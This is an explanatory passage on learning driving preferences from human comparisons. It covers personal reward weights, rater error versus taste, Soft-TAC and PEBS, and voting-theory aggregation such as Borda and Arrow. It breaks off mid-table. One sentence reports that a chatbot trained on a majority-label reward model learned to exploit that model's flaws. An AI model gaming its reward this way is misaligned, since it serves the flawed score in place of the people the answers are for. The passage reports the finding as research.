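Barreto and colleagues tested the method on text rather than driving, mostly with the simulated users mentioned earlier. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, so 8,192 different users were possible. Users always chose the answer with the better total across those properties. In the standard setting, the researchers trained a model on the choices of 60 such users without giving it the 13 properties, and it learned 32 features of its own. They then fitted weights for 500 new users and predicted those users' choices between other answers.

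| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy for new users |
|---|---|
| None (pooled model) | 62.6% |
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With 30 comparisons from a new user, the personal model beat the pooled model by 14 percentage points, and another 60 comparisons added little. With five or fewer, it did worse than the pooled model, because the fitting step uses only the new user's own answers, and so few answers cannot determine 32 weights.

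The researchers also tried to personalise the pooled model after training, by keeping its features and fitting new weights to ten comparisons per user. Accuracy was 62.9%, almost the same as without personalisation, while features learned with rater identifiers reached 70.5% from the same number of comparisons. A team that discards its identifiers may therefore be unable to personalise the model easily later. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given ten of a user's choices in the prompt, although newer models might.

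The improvement mentioned earlier came from increasing the number of raters from 20 to 100. The researchers kept the amount of training per rater roughly constant, so larger pools also had more training in total, and the result doesn't separate the effect of more people from the effect of more answers.

The advantage of personal weights also grew as the raters became more diverse. The researchers varied diversity by changing the probability that a rater likes any given property. When that probability is close to 1, nearly everyone agrees and a pooled model does well. At 0.5, likes and dislikes cancel out across the population, so a pooled model has nothing to learn. The personal model's accuracy hardly fell as diversity increased, provided the model had at least 32 features.

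In another test, the raters and the new users came from populations with different proportions of likes and dislikes. Both models did worse, but the pooled model's performance fell much more. This result is encouraging for a driving team whose raters are unrepresentative. If car enthusiasts and ordinary passengers care about the same things to different degrees, the team can still learn useful features from the enthusiasts, even though their average preferences would be a bad guide to what passengers want.

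The simulated users were easier to learn from than real people would be. They never made a mistake, and their preferences were weighted sums of features, as the model assumes. Real riders contradict themselves, so learning their preferences would probably take more than 30 comparisons.

Barreto and colleagues also ran a test with publicly available reward models, trained on real people's preferences, in place of users. They used eight models with one dataset and ten with another, and held out each in turn as the new user. With 50 comparisons, personal weights matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. But the researchers had first filtered the data to keep only pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority, which makes personalisation look more useful than it would be on an ordinary mixture of pairs. DriveCritic did the opposite and discarded ambiguous pairs.

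### Tests on driving

Driving researchers have fitted models to individuals in several ways. Katz and colleagues asked people how they wanted an automated car to drive. The method in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) would also ask them this. *Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), *Drive My Way*, and *DriveDNA* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) instead modelled how people themselves drive.

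| Project | People | Tested on new people | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | 15 licensed drivers | No | How they want the car to drive |
| Theiner and colleagues | A simulated passenger | Only on one new driving style | Intended: how passengers want to be driven. Tested: how someone drives |
| Dong and colleagues | 50 drivers in a simulator | No | How they drive |
| *Drive My Way* | 30 drivers in a simulator | Yes, five | How they drive |
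| Wang and colleagues | 465 drivers on real roads | Yes | How they drive |

None of the five tested whether a model could predict how new people want to be driven.

Katz and colleagues come closest to the right question. Each driver compared 175 pairs of trajectories, shown from above, and chose the one they wanted the car to follow. The researchers used the first 100 pairs to train networks and choose among them, and the other 75 for testing. Adding the learned feature raised accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. It did not improve accuracy for the fifteenth, whose highest-scoring trajectory was also the only unsafe one. Each network learned from one driver alone, so nothing carried over to other drivers. The researchers left a feature shared by all drivers to future work.

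Theiner and colleagues' method learns five weights from a passenger's comparisons between pairs of rides. The weights penalise speeding up, braking, cornering forces and sudden changes in lengthwise or sideways acceleration. Without prior information, the method may put the passenger through many unpleasant rides before it finds a good one, so the researchers start it with 243 artificial comparisons based on other people's recorded driving. They treat these as less reliable than the passenger's own answers, so that the passenger can overrule them.

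In one simulated run, the informed method's first comparison included a style that the ordinary method took about 60 comparisons to match. The informed method also mostly avoided extreme driving. The passenger was a program that preferred rides resembling a recorded driving style. Advanced drivers, told to drive comfortably or quickly, had recorded 22 laps of a test track in five styles. Four styles supplied the artificial comparisons, and the fifth supplied the simulated passenger's preferences. The result shows that some drivers' data can help a system find another driver's style, but that driver may want to be driven differently. Each comparison took two laps of a 2.4-kilometre track, so a real passenger would have to ride 240 kilometres to make 50 comparisons.

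Dong and colleagues recorded 50 people driving the same simulated routes several times and fine-tuned a general driving model on each person's recordings. They scored similarity of driving style from 0 to 1. Repeated drives by the same person scored 0.94 against each other, and drives by different people scored 0.68. On average, the general model scored 0.665 against each driver, and the personal models scored 0.680 against their own drivers. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different sets of drives, but a personal model seems to have resembled its driver about as much as one driver resembles another.

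The personal models also beat models fine-tuned on aggressive, normal or conservative driving, which scored between 0.61 and 0.62. These style models also scored below the general model they started from, so something other than the coarseness of the three categories may have held them back. That makes the comparison weaker evidence against training one model per style. In a vote, 50 people chose the personalised driving over the general model's in 76% of cases on one route and 72% on the other. Dong and colleagues interpret this as agreement with how people perceive style, which is different from wanting to ride in the car.

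*Drive My Way* needs no comparisons from a new driver. Its network learns to match drivers' questionnaire answers about their background, experience and usual reasons for driving with recordings of how they drive. The system can then drive in the style it predicts for someone who has only filled in the questionnaire. The researchers grouped drivers with similar recordings and checked whether the car's driving fell into the right group. It did on 11 of 12 test routes for each of two drivers from the training data, and on 10 of 12 for each of two new drivers. This is the most encouraging result on new people, but it covers few drivers in detail and shows only that the system identified the type of driver.

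Wang and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 975 hours of everyday driving in 115 car models. Their best model scored whether two stretches of driving came from the same person. With new drivers, it gave a same-driver pair a higher score than a different-driver pair 93.5% of the time. Some of this came from recognising circumstances, such as the car or the traffic. When they compared only stretches with the same car model, the same type of situation and similar speeds, the figure fell to 81.1%, still far above chance.

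Recognising drivers was much easier than using information about them to predict their driving. Five minutes of a new driver's data reduced the error in predicting the car's motion over the next five seconds by only 0.8%. When the researchers gave the predictor the representation that was best at recognising drivers, its error rose slightly. Perhaps the five seconds of motion that every predictor received already showed how briskly the person was driving, and the next few seconds depended mostly on traffic. So the small gain doesn't show that personalising a ride would bring little benefit. But a model that reliably recognises a driver may still not predict well what that driver will do next, let alone how they would like to be driven.

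### Features that the raters never reveal

Fitting new weights works only if the shared features include what the new rider cares about. Suppose that none of the raters gets motion sick. Their answers don't train the network to detect swaying, so it learns only features for progress, distance and smoothness of braking. A rider who does get sick then compares two trajectories through a series of bends that are equal on all three features, but one involves much more swaying. The model gives both the same score whatever the weights, so it predicts a 50% chance that the rider will choose either one, even though the rider would choose the same one every time.

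If swaying usually comes with speed, the fitting step may instead lower the weight that the rider's reward model gives to progress. The car would then sway less in bends, but it would also drive more slowly on straight roads, where the rider didn't mind speed.

Barreto and colleagues' simulation could not reveal this problem because every simulated user cared about all 13 properties. Many driving preferences probably involve features that matter a great deal to a few people but not to most. The table shows how often a randomly chosen pool would include nobody who cares about such a feature.

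| Share of people who care | 5 raters | 20 raters | 60 raters | Raters needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 11 |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 30% | 149 |

Including at least one such person is necessary but may not be enough, because training may treat a single rater's unusual answers as noise. The people who matter most may also drop out of the data, as the motion-sick participants in Haselberger and colleagues' study did.

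Neither a larger pool nor more comparisons can reveal a preference that depends on information missing from the model's inputs. Katz and colleagues first gave their network the distance between the two cars but not which one was in front. For one participant, the learned feature treated being ahead of the other car and being behind it as equally good. After they added an input for how the gap was changing, the feature showed that this participant preferred to be in front.

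The form of a feature can also rule out a preference. In the same experiment, the hand-written speed feature is highest at a fixed target speed, and its weight can only be positive or zero. The model can therefore represent a rater who is indifferent to speed, but not one who prefers to drive at four fifths of the target speed on an empty road. Motion sickness is also hard to capture because it builds up over time. A reward that adds up forces moment by moment, like the one used by Theiner and colleagues, penalises a bend in the twentieth minute no more than the same bend in the first. Ratings of five-second clips would never show this build-up.

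Some methods favour features that differ between the current drivers. Dong and colleagues described driving style using the ten measurements that varied most among their 50 drivers. This is a sensible way to tell those drivers apart, but it could discard a measurement that matters greatly to someone outside the group.

### Finding or replacing a missing feature

The most direct remedy is to recruit raters who differ in ways that affect the ride. A team that wants to learn about motion sickness can look for people who suffer from it, since a random pool may not include enough of them. The team also needs to give them rides long enough to make them feel unwell, or at least to bring on the first symptoms, which raises practical and ethical problems that a survey of video clips avoids.

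Designers can also add a feature that no rater has revealed, and Barreto and colleagues note that their method makes it easy to combine hand-written features with learned ones. For example, an engineer could include a standard measure of motion sickness and let each rider's answers set its weight. Hand-written features only cover problems that somebody has already thought of. To handle other problems, a team could learn a personal feature for each rider, as Katz and colleagues did. That took about 100 comparisons per person, and it would still fail if the inputs lacked the relevant information.

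Choosing questions carefully reduces the burden on the rider. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a car asks which of two actions the person prefers, but only when the answer is likely to improve its driving enough to justify asking. The system estimates this improvement by comparing the expected reward of acting now with the expected reward of acting after the person answers.

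For example, the hurried rater gave trajectory A a score of 21 and trajectory B a score of 20, while the cautious rater gave them 13 and 15. If a new rider is equally likely to be like either rater, the car's best choice is B, with an expected score of 17.5. Asking the rider and getting a reliable answer would raise the expected score to (21 + 15)/2, or 18, so the question is worth 0.5 points. If the probability that the rider is hurried were 95%, the same question would add only 0.1 points, which probably wouldn't justify the interruption.

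In simulated motorway driving, where people differed over lanes, speed, acceleration and following distance, Myers and colleagues' method produced better driving with fewer questions than two simpler methods of choosing when to ask. People who tried the system online also preferred its questions and its driving. But the car could only choose among the kinds of preference included in its training. If motion sickness was not among them, the method would rate no question about it as worth asking. Katz and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since they built their questions entirely from the hand-written features.

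A team can at least check for this by setting aside some of each rider's answers, including some about randomly chosen pairs, and testing how well the personal model predicts them. If a rider answers consistently when shown the same pair again but the model keeps predicting that rider's choices wrongly, the model is probably missing something, and someone should ask the rider what it is.

Until a rider has answered enough questions, the car can use the group average. In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, this would have been the better choice for users who had made five comparisons or fewer. The car can also make the change gradually by starting with the average weights and adjusting them after each answer, much as the passenger's own comparisons replace the artificial ones in Theiner and colleagues' method. This also prevents the weight on progress in the worked example from growing towards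 infinity, as it would have under plain logistic regression if the rider had chosen the trajectory with more progress ten times out of ten.

Falling back to the group average protects riders from badly estimated weights, but it can't supply a feature that the whole pool lacks. A rider who gets motion sick, for example, would be given the average preferences of people who don't.

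## Treating disagreement as rating error

Personal reward models are built on the assumption that raters disagree because their tastes differ. Many teams instead assume that every pair has a right answer and that raters who miss it have made a mistake. They try to clean the labels before training or train in a way that tolerates bad ones.

### Why error is a reasonable first guess

People often contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged 75 of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They made the same choice only 68% of the time. If each person had a fixed preference and sometimes reported it wrongly at random, an error rate of about one in five would produce that figure. Two people with identical preferences and that error rate would also agree only 68% of the time, so raters can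 disagree often without differing in taste.

Discussion can remove much of the disagreement between raters. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes a 2020 project in which researchers compared summaries of online posts. The researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussing them. Agreement across the whole dataset was 72%, and using the majority of three answers raised it to 77%.

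Sometimes raters can't see what they need to judge a clip. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, showed 50 people each pair of clips of a simulated walking figure. On 27 of the first 200 pairs, the majority answered "cannot tell". Driving raters have a similar problem when a video hides a collision. They may also tire late in a session, or give a 6 where someone else would give an 8. A clear rubric helps raters score consistently, and voting reduces random errors. If raters independently get 20% of pairs wrong, the majority of three gets about 10% wrong and the majority of five about 6%.

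But careless answers do not always cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent raters from existing datasets about language models. The majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters had leaned in one direction, so recruiting more people like them would have reduced the noise in the average but left it biased.

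### Four ways to use a split vote

Suppose ten people compare trajectories A and B, and seven choose A. The table shows what a reward model would learn from this pair alone.

| Method | Training label | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A is better | A's lead should be as large as possible |
| Dropping disputed pairs | None | Only what other pairs imply |
| Soft label | 70% chose A | A leads by ln(7/3), or 0.85 points |
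| Mean and spread | 70% chose A | A leads by 0.52 times the combined spread |

Majority labels are the usual choice, and under them a 7–3 vote gives the same label as a 10–0 vote. This does little harm if the three dissenters made mistakes, but if the same kind of person is repeatedly outvoted, their preferences disappear from the data. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent some demographic groups.

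Dropping disputed pairs removes many errors, but also most of the evidence about taste. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a narrower filter that removes only labels that contradict the stated preference. For driving, this filter would discard an answer that gave A an 8 and B a 5 but said B was better. It would keep both answers if two people preferred A but disagreed about how bad B was.

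A soft label keeps the share of votes, and pooling all ten answers as separate examples has the same effect. But Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking one response's lead in score. A lead of 0.85 for A could mean that nearly everyone finds A slightly better, or that most people much prefer A and the rest strongly dislike it.

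Soft labels also need several raters per pair. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how raters would split when only one person had answered. They asked a language model to judge each pair ten times. The more its answers agreed, the further the reward model had to score the preferred text above the other. A unanimous result added 1 point to the required lead, a 7–3 result added 0.4 and an even split added nothing. They tested this on 150 pairs of texts, for which three people had estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 where several answers could be good, and stayed at 0.80 where only one was right. A driving team would need to check that a language model's answers vary where passengers disagree, and not just where the model is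 unsure.

### Predicting a spread as well as a mean

The fourth method treats each trajectory's reward as a bell curve, with a mean r and a standard deviation s that represents disagreement. The probability of choosing A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. This model can in principle give two trajectories the same average reward but show that one of them divides people more.

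Pairwise preferences alone cannot determine r and s, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predictions unchanged. For example, A has a 69% chance of being preferred whether it leads by one point with a combined spread of 2 or by two points with a combined spread of 4. Fang and colleagues show that r and s can be determined if we also know how likely each item is to score above a low threshold and above a high one.

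For example, suppose 84% of people would rate a trajectory above 4 and 50% would rate it above 7. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the mean is 7 and 4 is one standard deviation below it, so the standard deviation is 3. If 98% would rate another trajectory above 4 and 50% above 7, its mean is also 7, but 4 is about two standard deviations below it, so the standard deviation is only about 1.5.

### Correcting each rater's use of the scale

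When raters give marks, some of their disagreement comes from how they use the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models each person's mark as

mark = slope × model's reward + offset + error

The offset shows how generous the person is, and the slope shows how far their marks spread out as quality changes. With few marks, a separate fit for each person mostly captures chance. PEBS therefore moves each estimate towards the average for all raters, a standard technique called shrinkage. The share of a person's estimated offset that it keeps is, in simplified form,

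weight = between-rater variance / (between-rater variance + error variance / number of ratings)

Suppose a rater's marks average 20 points above the model's prediction over five ratings. If the error variance is 400 per rating, the average of five errors has a variance of 80. If raters' true offsets have a variance of 100, the weight on the observed average is 100/180, or 0.56, and the estimated offset shrinks from 20 points to about 11. With the same 20-point average, the estimate would be 4 points after one rating and about 17 after 20 ratings.

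The offset matters when a team turns marks from different people into pairs. Suppose a strict rater gives trajectory A 60 and the generous rater gives B 70. B is ahead on the raw marks, but subtracting 11 points from the generous rater's mark puts A ahead by a point. The offset cancels out when one person judges both trajectories.

Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 people's ratings of chatbot answers. The typical error in predicting a person's ratings fell by 8.6%, from 25.5 points with one correction for everybody to 23.3 with PEBS. Nearly all of the gain came from the offsets. PEBS did worse than the common correction with about three ratings per person, but better with five or more. It made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Estimates for people who give few ratings move furthest towards the average, so Raj recommends checking whether these people come disproportionately from minority groups.

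With or without PEBS, the model picked the answer a person preferred 68.3% of the time, because a positive slope and an offset can stretch and shift someone's scores but can't reorder them. Even if the method made the hurried and the cautious rater equally generous, they would still disagree about which trajectory was better. Raj also found that differences in slope mostly reflected people's values, not random noise. A driving team that gave every rater the same slope before pooling their scores could therefore remove evidence that some people care much more than others about how the car drives.

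### How Soft-TAC ignores labels it cannot fit

A team can also leave the labels alone and change how training responds to them. Muslimani and colleagues designed Soft-TAC around a simple measure of alignment, the number of pairs the reward model ranks as the rater did, minus the number it ranks the other way, divided by the total. Counts change in jumps, which makes them hard to optimise, so Soft-TAC replaces each +1 or −1 with a smooth curve:

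loss = 1 − average of tanh(α × lead)

The lead is the score of the trajectory the rater chose minus the score of the other one. It is negative when the model disagrees with the rater. The tanh function runs from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises. In the table, α is 1 and "pull" is the size of the gradient, or how strongly a label pushes the model towards the rater's answer.

| Lead of the rater's choice | Cross-entropy loss | Cross-entropy pull | Soft-TAC loss | Soft-TAC pull |
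|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 1.76 | 0.42 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 1.995 | 0.01 |

Under cross-entropy, a label's gradient grows as the model's prediction moves further from the label. Soft-TAC's gradient is largest when the model's prediction is uncertain and nearly zero when the model confidently predicts the opposite of the label, because tanh is nearly flat there. Labels that the model can't fit without making its other predictions worse therefore end up with little effect on training.

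Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge that those labels may be mistakes, or may be correct judgements that depend on something the model's features leave out. The lap-time labels in Gran Turismo 7 contained no rating error, so any that Soft-TAC set aside were ones the reward model couldn't fit.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, noise does not change the best reward. Suppose a pair has a correct label, and raters give the wrong one with probability η. For any prediction, the losses on the two possible labels add up to 2. If the loss on the correct label is L, the loss on the wrong one is 2 − L, and the expected loss is

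(1 − η)L + η(2 − L) = 2η + (1 − 2η)L

The first term does not depend on the reward model. As long as η is below one half, the second term is smallest when L is smallest, just as it would be with perfect labels. Cross-entropy losses on opposite labels do not sum to a constant, so this proof does not apply to them.

The theorem requires η to be below one half on every pair, although it can vary between pairs. It also assumes that α grows without limit and that at least one available reward function ranks every pair correctly. Without such a function, uneven noise could change which ranking errors add least to the loss. The result concerns the average over unlimited data, so it does not guarantee good performance with 118 pairs.

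The advantage has been modest outside Gran Turismo. With human labels, Soft-TAC did better than cross-entropy on a simulated moon lander (70% of landings on the pad against 50%), the Reacher arm (−23 against −31) and the Hopper leg (1,011 against 991), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

### When the minority means it

Suppose 100 people compare gentle and brisk following, and 60 choose gentle and 40 choose brisk. Each person would give the same answer again next week, so nobody has made a mistake. Under the theorem, the majority's choice can still count as correct and the other 40 answers as noise with η = 0.4. The expected loss is then 0.8 + 0.2L, the same as if everyone preferred gentle following and 40% of the answers were mistakes.

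If 60 answers favor gentle following and 40 don't, cross-entropy training would give gentle following a lead of ln(60/40), about 0.41 points, which reflects the divided opinion. With Soft-TAC, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, because the 60 answers always outweigh the 40, so training widens the lead as far as it can unless other data limits it. Soft-TAC thus acts like a majority vote, even if the team never counts votes. If the team recruited a few more brisk drivers and the split became 40–60, the supposedly correct answer would reverse without anyone changing their mind.

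Research on noisy labels seldom tests for this. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies losses with the same mathematical property, and one of its tests randomly flips 10% to 40% of the labels on pairs of digit images. The flipped labels are errors by design, so success shows that the loss handles errors. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), on image generation, goes further and aims at "rectifying the negative influence of minority preferences". That is sensible if the minority clicked carelessly, but in the following-distance example it would mean treating people's real preferences as errors.

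Muslimani and colleagues leave reconciling different experts' preferences to future work. A loss function can make training follow the majority, but that doesn't settle whether a car should follow the majority when groups have opposing preferences.

### Whether agreed labels train better models

If disagreement were mostly error, training on the pairs raters agreed on most should give the best results. Gooding and Mansoor tested this in 2023 with summaries from older language models. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 pairs each. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a range of agreement, and one was chosen at random. When tested on 1,267 other pairs, the model trained on a range of agreement was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was the least accurate.

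They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of other summaries. For factual consistency, the high-agreement model had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the experts, and the mixed model had 0.35. For relevance, the mixed model did better, with 0.74 against 0.51. Perhaps a model mostly learns to spot obvious faults from pairs that everyone agrees on, and learns finer distinctions from closer pairs.

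Metcalf and colleagues found a similar result for movement. They trained rewards for a simulated figure on 100 of the 200 pairs from the first round of labelling. In the table, a score of 1 means the figure performed as well as one trained with the task's own reward.

| Task | Highest agreement | Random selection | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Walking | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
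| Running | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.87 |

Random pairs did better than the pairs with the highest agreement for standing and walking, and the difference for running was within a standard deviation. The highest- and lowest-agreement sets shared 27 pairs, which makes them harder to compare. This was also a single early round of training, when the figure still moved mostly at random.

Both experiments suggest that teams should keep some disputed pairs, although the most disputed pairs make poor training data on their own. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which trains chatbots to be engaging, also found that pairs with conflicting labels were useful for training. But these experiments can't show whether the dissenters were mistaken. Metcalf and colleagues asked which clip better showed a given movement and scored the results with the task's own reward, which doesn't account for differences in taste.

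Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagree using two datasets of chatbot answers, with three to five people rating each pair. Raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in the other dataset. In the samples the researchers read, style or unclear requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, while errors in the chatbot's answers played a part in 14% and 24%. They also trained several reward models on MultiPref. The last column shows how well each model's output separated disputed pairs from agreed ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

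| Reward model | Accuracy | Detecting disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 |
| Bradley–Terry, all answers | 64.8% | 0.44 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.62 |

The model that predicted a spread was no better than the other two at choosing the preferred answer, but only it could identify where people would disagree. A driving team might not need such a model to find disagreement, since the random forest trained on Motional's data was less confident on disputed pairs without predicting a spread.

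Fang and colleagues ran the newest experiments, also on text, training models on four datasets with split votes. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, models trained on MultiPref scored higher with majority labels than with soft labels (75.9% against 71.7%), but models trained on another dataset, HelpSteer3, scored higher with soft labels (79.4% against 77.7%). Models trained on soft labels more often gave realistic probabilities. When the researchers used the MultiPref reward models to train chatbots, the one trained with the majority-label model soon gave worse answers because it learned to exploit the reward model's flaws.

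Adding the two thresholds raised RewardBench accuracy on MultiPref to between 78% and 82%, from 73% for a plain mean-and-spread model. But other AI models, not the human raters, supplied the threshold labels, so part of the gain may come from those models' judgement. Each AI judge also gave only one score per answer, which doesn't show how much people differ. A driving team could avoid both problems by asking its own raters whether each trajectory is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent.

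### Telling error from taste

A team that shows people the same pair twice should wait several days, hide the earlier answer, and swap the two clips' positions so that someone who always picks the left clip does not look consistent. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which asks people to choose suitable actions for a robot, repeats the same 20 scenarios for every participant and gives more weight to people who answer consistently.

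The team can then compare how often raters agree with themselves and with each other. Two of Motional's raters would agree on an estimated 75% of pairs. If each rater also repeated their own answer on only 75% of pairs, random error could explain all the disagreement. If they repeated it on 95%, random error would account for only about five of the 25 percentage points of disagreement, and the rest would come from stable differences between the raters.

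Repeated comparisons also help to interpret how strongly people say they prefer something. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 74% of their "much better" choices but only 59% of their "slightly better" ones. These figures come from just 46 and 29 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless kept only the "much better" pairs for training and testing their reward model. A driving team that did the same would discard many mild preferences, some of which could matter to a passenger on every trip.

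Raters who give stable answers may still disagree because they interpret the question differently, not because their tastes differ. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a repeat test while answering a different question from everyone else. A driving rater who takes "better" to mean "more legal" would do the same.

Asking for reasons can separate these cases. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. They then judged whether the explanations, including their own, were valid. The researchers counted a label as an error only if nobody who had given a reason for it still accepted that reason. *EVADE* (2025) uses explanations written by language models to look for errors. That would be risky for driving preferences, because a model can write a plausible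 reason for a choice that nobody meant to make.

For driving, a team could combine both tests as follows.

| On repeating the pair | Reason the rater gives | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | "They seemed about the same" | Weak preference | Keep both answers as a near-tie |
| Answer changes | "I missed the cyclist" | Rating error | Correct the label |
| Answer stays the same | "Neither car hit anything", when one did | Unclear clip | Improve the clip and ask again |
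| Answer stays the same | "I chose the legal one" | Different reading of the question | Reword the question |
| Answer stays the same | "I'd rather wait than brake hard" | Taste | Keep the answer and the rater's identifier |

People sometimes invent reasons for a choice after making it, so a rater's reason is most convincing when it predicts their choices on other pairs. For example, a rater who says they would rather wait than brake hard should make the same trade-off at a junction and behind a bus.

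Each repeated pair uses a label that could have covered a new scene. Measuring self-agreement to within about five percentage points takes roughly 300 repeated pairs, and more if the labels come from only a few people.

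## Combining conflicting preferences into one reward

Even after a team corrects mistakes and clears up misunderstandings, some raters will still want different rides. If the car can drive only one way, the team needs an aggregation rule, which turns several people's preferences into one ranking or reward. Pooling everyone's answers is also an aggregation rule, even if nobody deliberately chose it.

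Suppose all riders understand three trajectories and value them from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of riders | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 40% of riders | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Average over all riders | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Value to the worse-off group | 0 | 3 | 5 |

A wins a majority vote, because 60% of riders like it best. B has the highest average, because it gives the larger group one point less than A but the smaller group three points more. C is best for the worse-off group, because nobody gets less than 5. Collecting more answers wouldn't settle which option to choose, because the table already shows exactly what everyone wants.

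### What pooled training picks

Reward models usually learn from choices, not from values like these. Suppose riders always choose the trajectory they value more, and the team pools equal numbers of answers about each pair. A then beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by 60% to 40%. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model scores A 0.27 points above B and B 0.27 above C, so it ranks A first.

The Borda count, a voting rule, gives the same order. It scores each option by the average share of votes it wins against the others, which is 60% for A, 50% for B and 40% for C. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their Borda counts if the data are unlimited, raters compare every pair equally often, and each option can have its own score.

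Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research that applies voting theory to AI training, give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change to one option's score can't reduce the loss. For every option, this requires

average predicted chance of winning = average share of votes won

The model predicts that A has a 57% chance of beating B and a 63% chance of beating C. The average is 60%, which matches A's actual share of wins. An option with a higher score always has a higher average chance of winning, so the scores and the Borda counts must rank the options the same way.

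The count doesn't reflect how much riders like or dislike each option. If the larger group valued B at 6 instead of 9, everyone's answers would stay the same, but A would have the highest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons like these, however many there are. Pooled training does recover that order if people's values spread around the average in the same way for every option. That condition fails here, because riders value A at either 0 or 10 but all value C at 5.

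When riders answer inconsistently, their pooled votes partly reflect how strongly they prefer one trajectory to another. Suppose each rider's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the values in the table as scores. The larger group picks A over B 73% of the time because it scores A one point higher, while the smaller group picks B 95% of the time. B wins 54% of the pooled votes against A and has a Borda count of 59%, compared with A's 53%. Doubling every value would make riders more consistent and put A ahead again. The winning trajectory can therefore depend on how consistently riders answer.

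The survey also covers how far pooled training can fall short of the best option. This depends on η, which measures how sharply choices respond to differences in value. When η is large, the best option's average value can be at least about η times that of the option chosen by pooled training. If each person makes only one comparison, any rule can choose an option whose average value is lower than the best option's by a factor of about η/2.

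### Arrow's theorem

The Borda count also depends on which trajectories raters see. Suppose the team adds B′, a copy of B with one needless tap of the brakes, which everyone likes slightly less than B. B wins every vote against B′, so its Borda count rises to 67% and it overtakes A, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options with many near-duplicates. It assumes that people split almost evenly between near-duplicates, but here everyone prefers B to B′, so it may not help.

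Riders can also gain by lying about their preferences. If the smaller group claimed to prefer B to C, B would win every vote against C and its count in the original three-way contest would rise to 70%. The group would get B, which it values at 3, instead of A, which it values at 0. Paid raters have little reason to lie, but owners might if their answers retrained the cars they ride in.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning any set of individual rankings into one group ranking can meet three conditions: it puts X above Y whenever everyone does, it ranks X against Y using only how people rank those two, and no one person's ranking always prevails. The Borda count fails the second condition, because adding B′ changed the order of A and B.

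Deciding each pair by majority vote avoids that problem, but the results may not form a ranking. Suppose one third of riders rank the trajectories A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Pooled training would give all three the same score. Halpern and colleagues describe another solution, a maximal lottery, which would choose each trajectory a third of the time. That treats the groups equally over many trips, but passengers may dislike not knowing how the car will drive.

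Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so it doesn't rule out adding up values like those in the table. But adding them requires deciding how one person's points compare with another's.

### Rewards that overrule everyone

So far each trajectory has had its own score, but a working reward model calculates scores from features. Suppose the trajectories differ in briskness and smoothness, and the two groups value them as follows:

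- larger group: 5 + briskness + 3 × smoothness
- smaller group: 5 − 3 × briskness + smoothness

These formulas reproduce the original values of A, B and C. The table adds a fourth trajectory, D, which is slower than C but as smooth as A and B.

| | Briskness | Smoothness | Value to 60% | Value to 40% | Pooled score |
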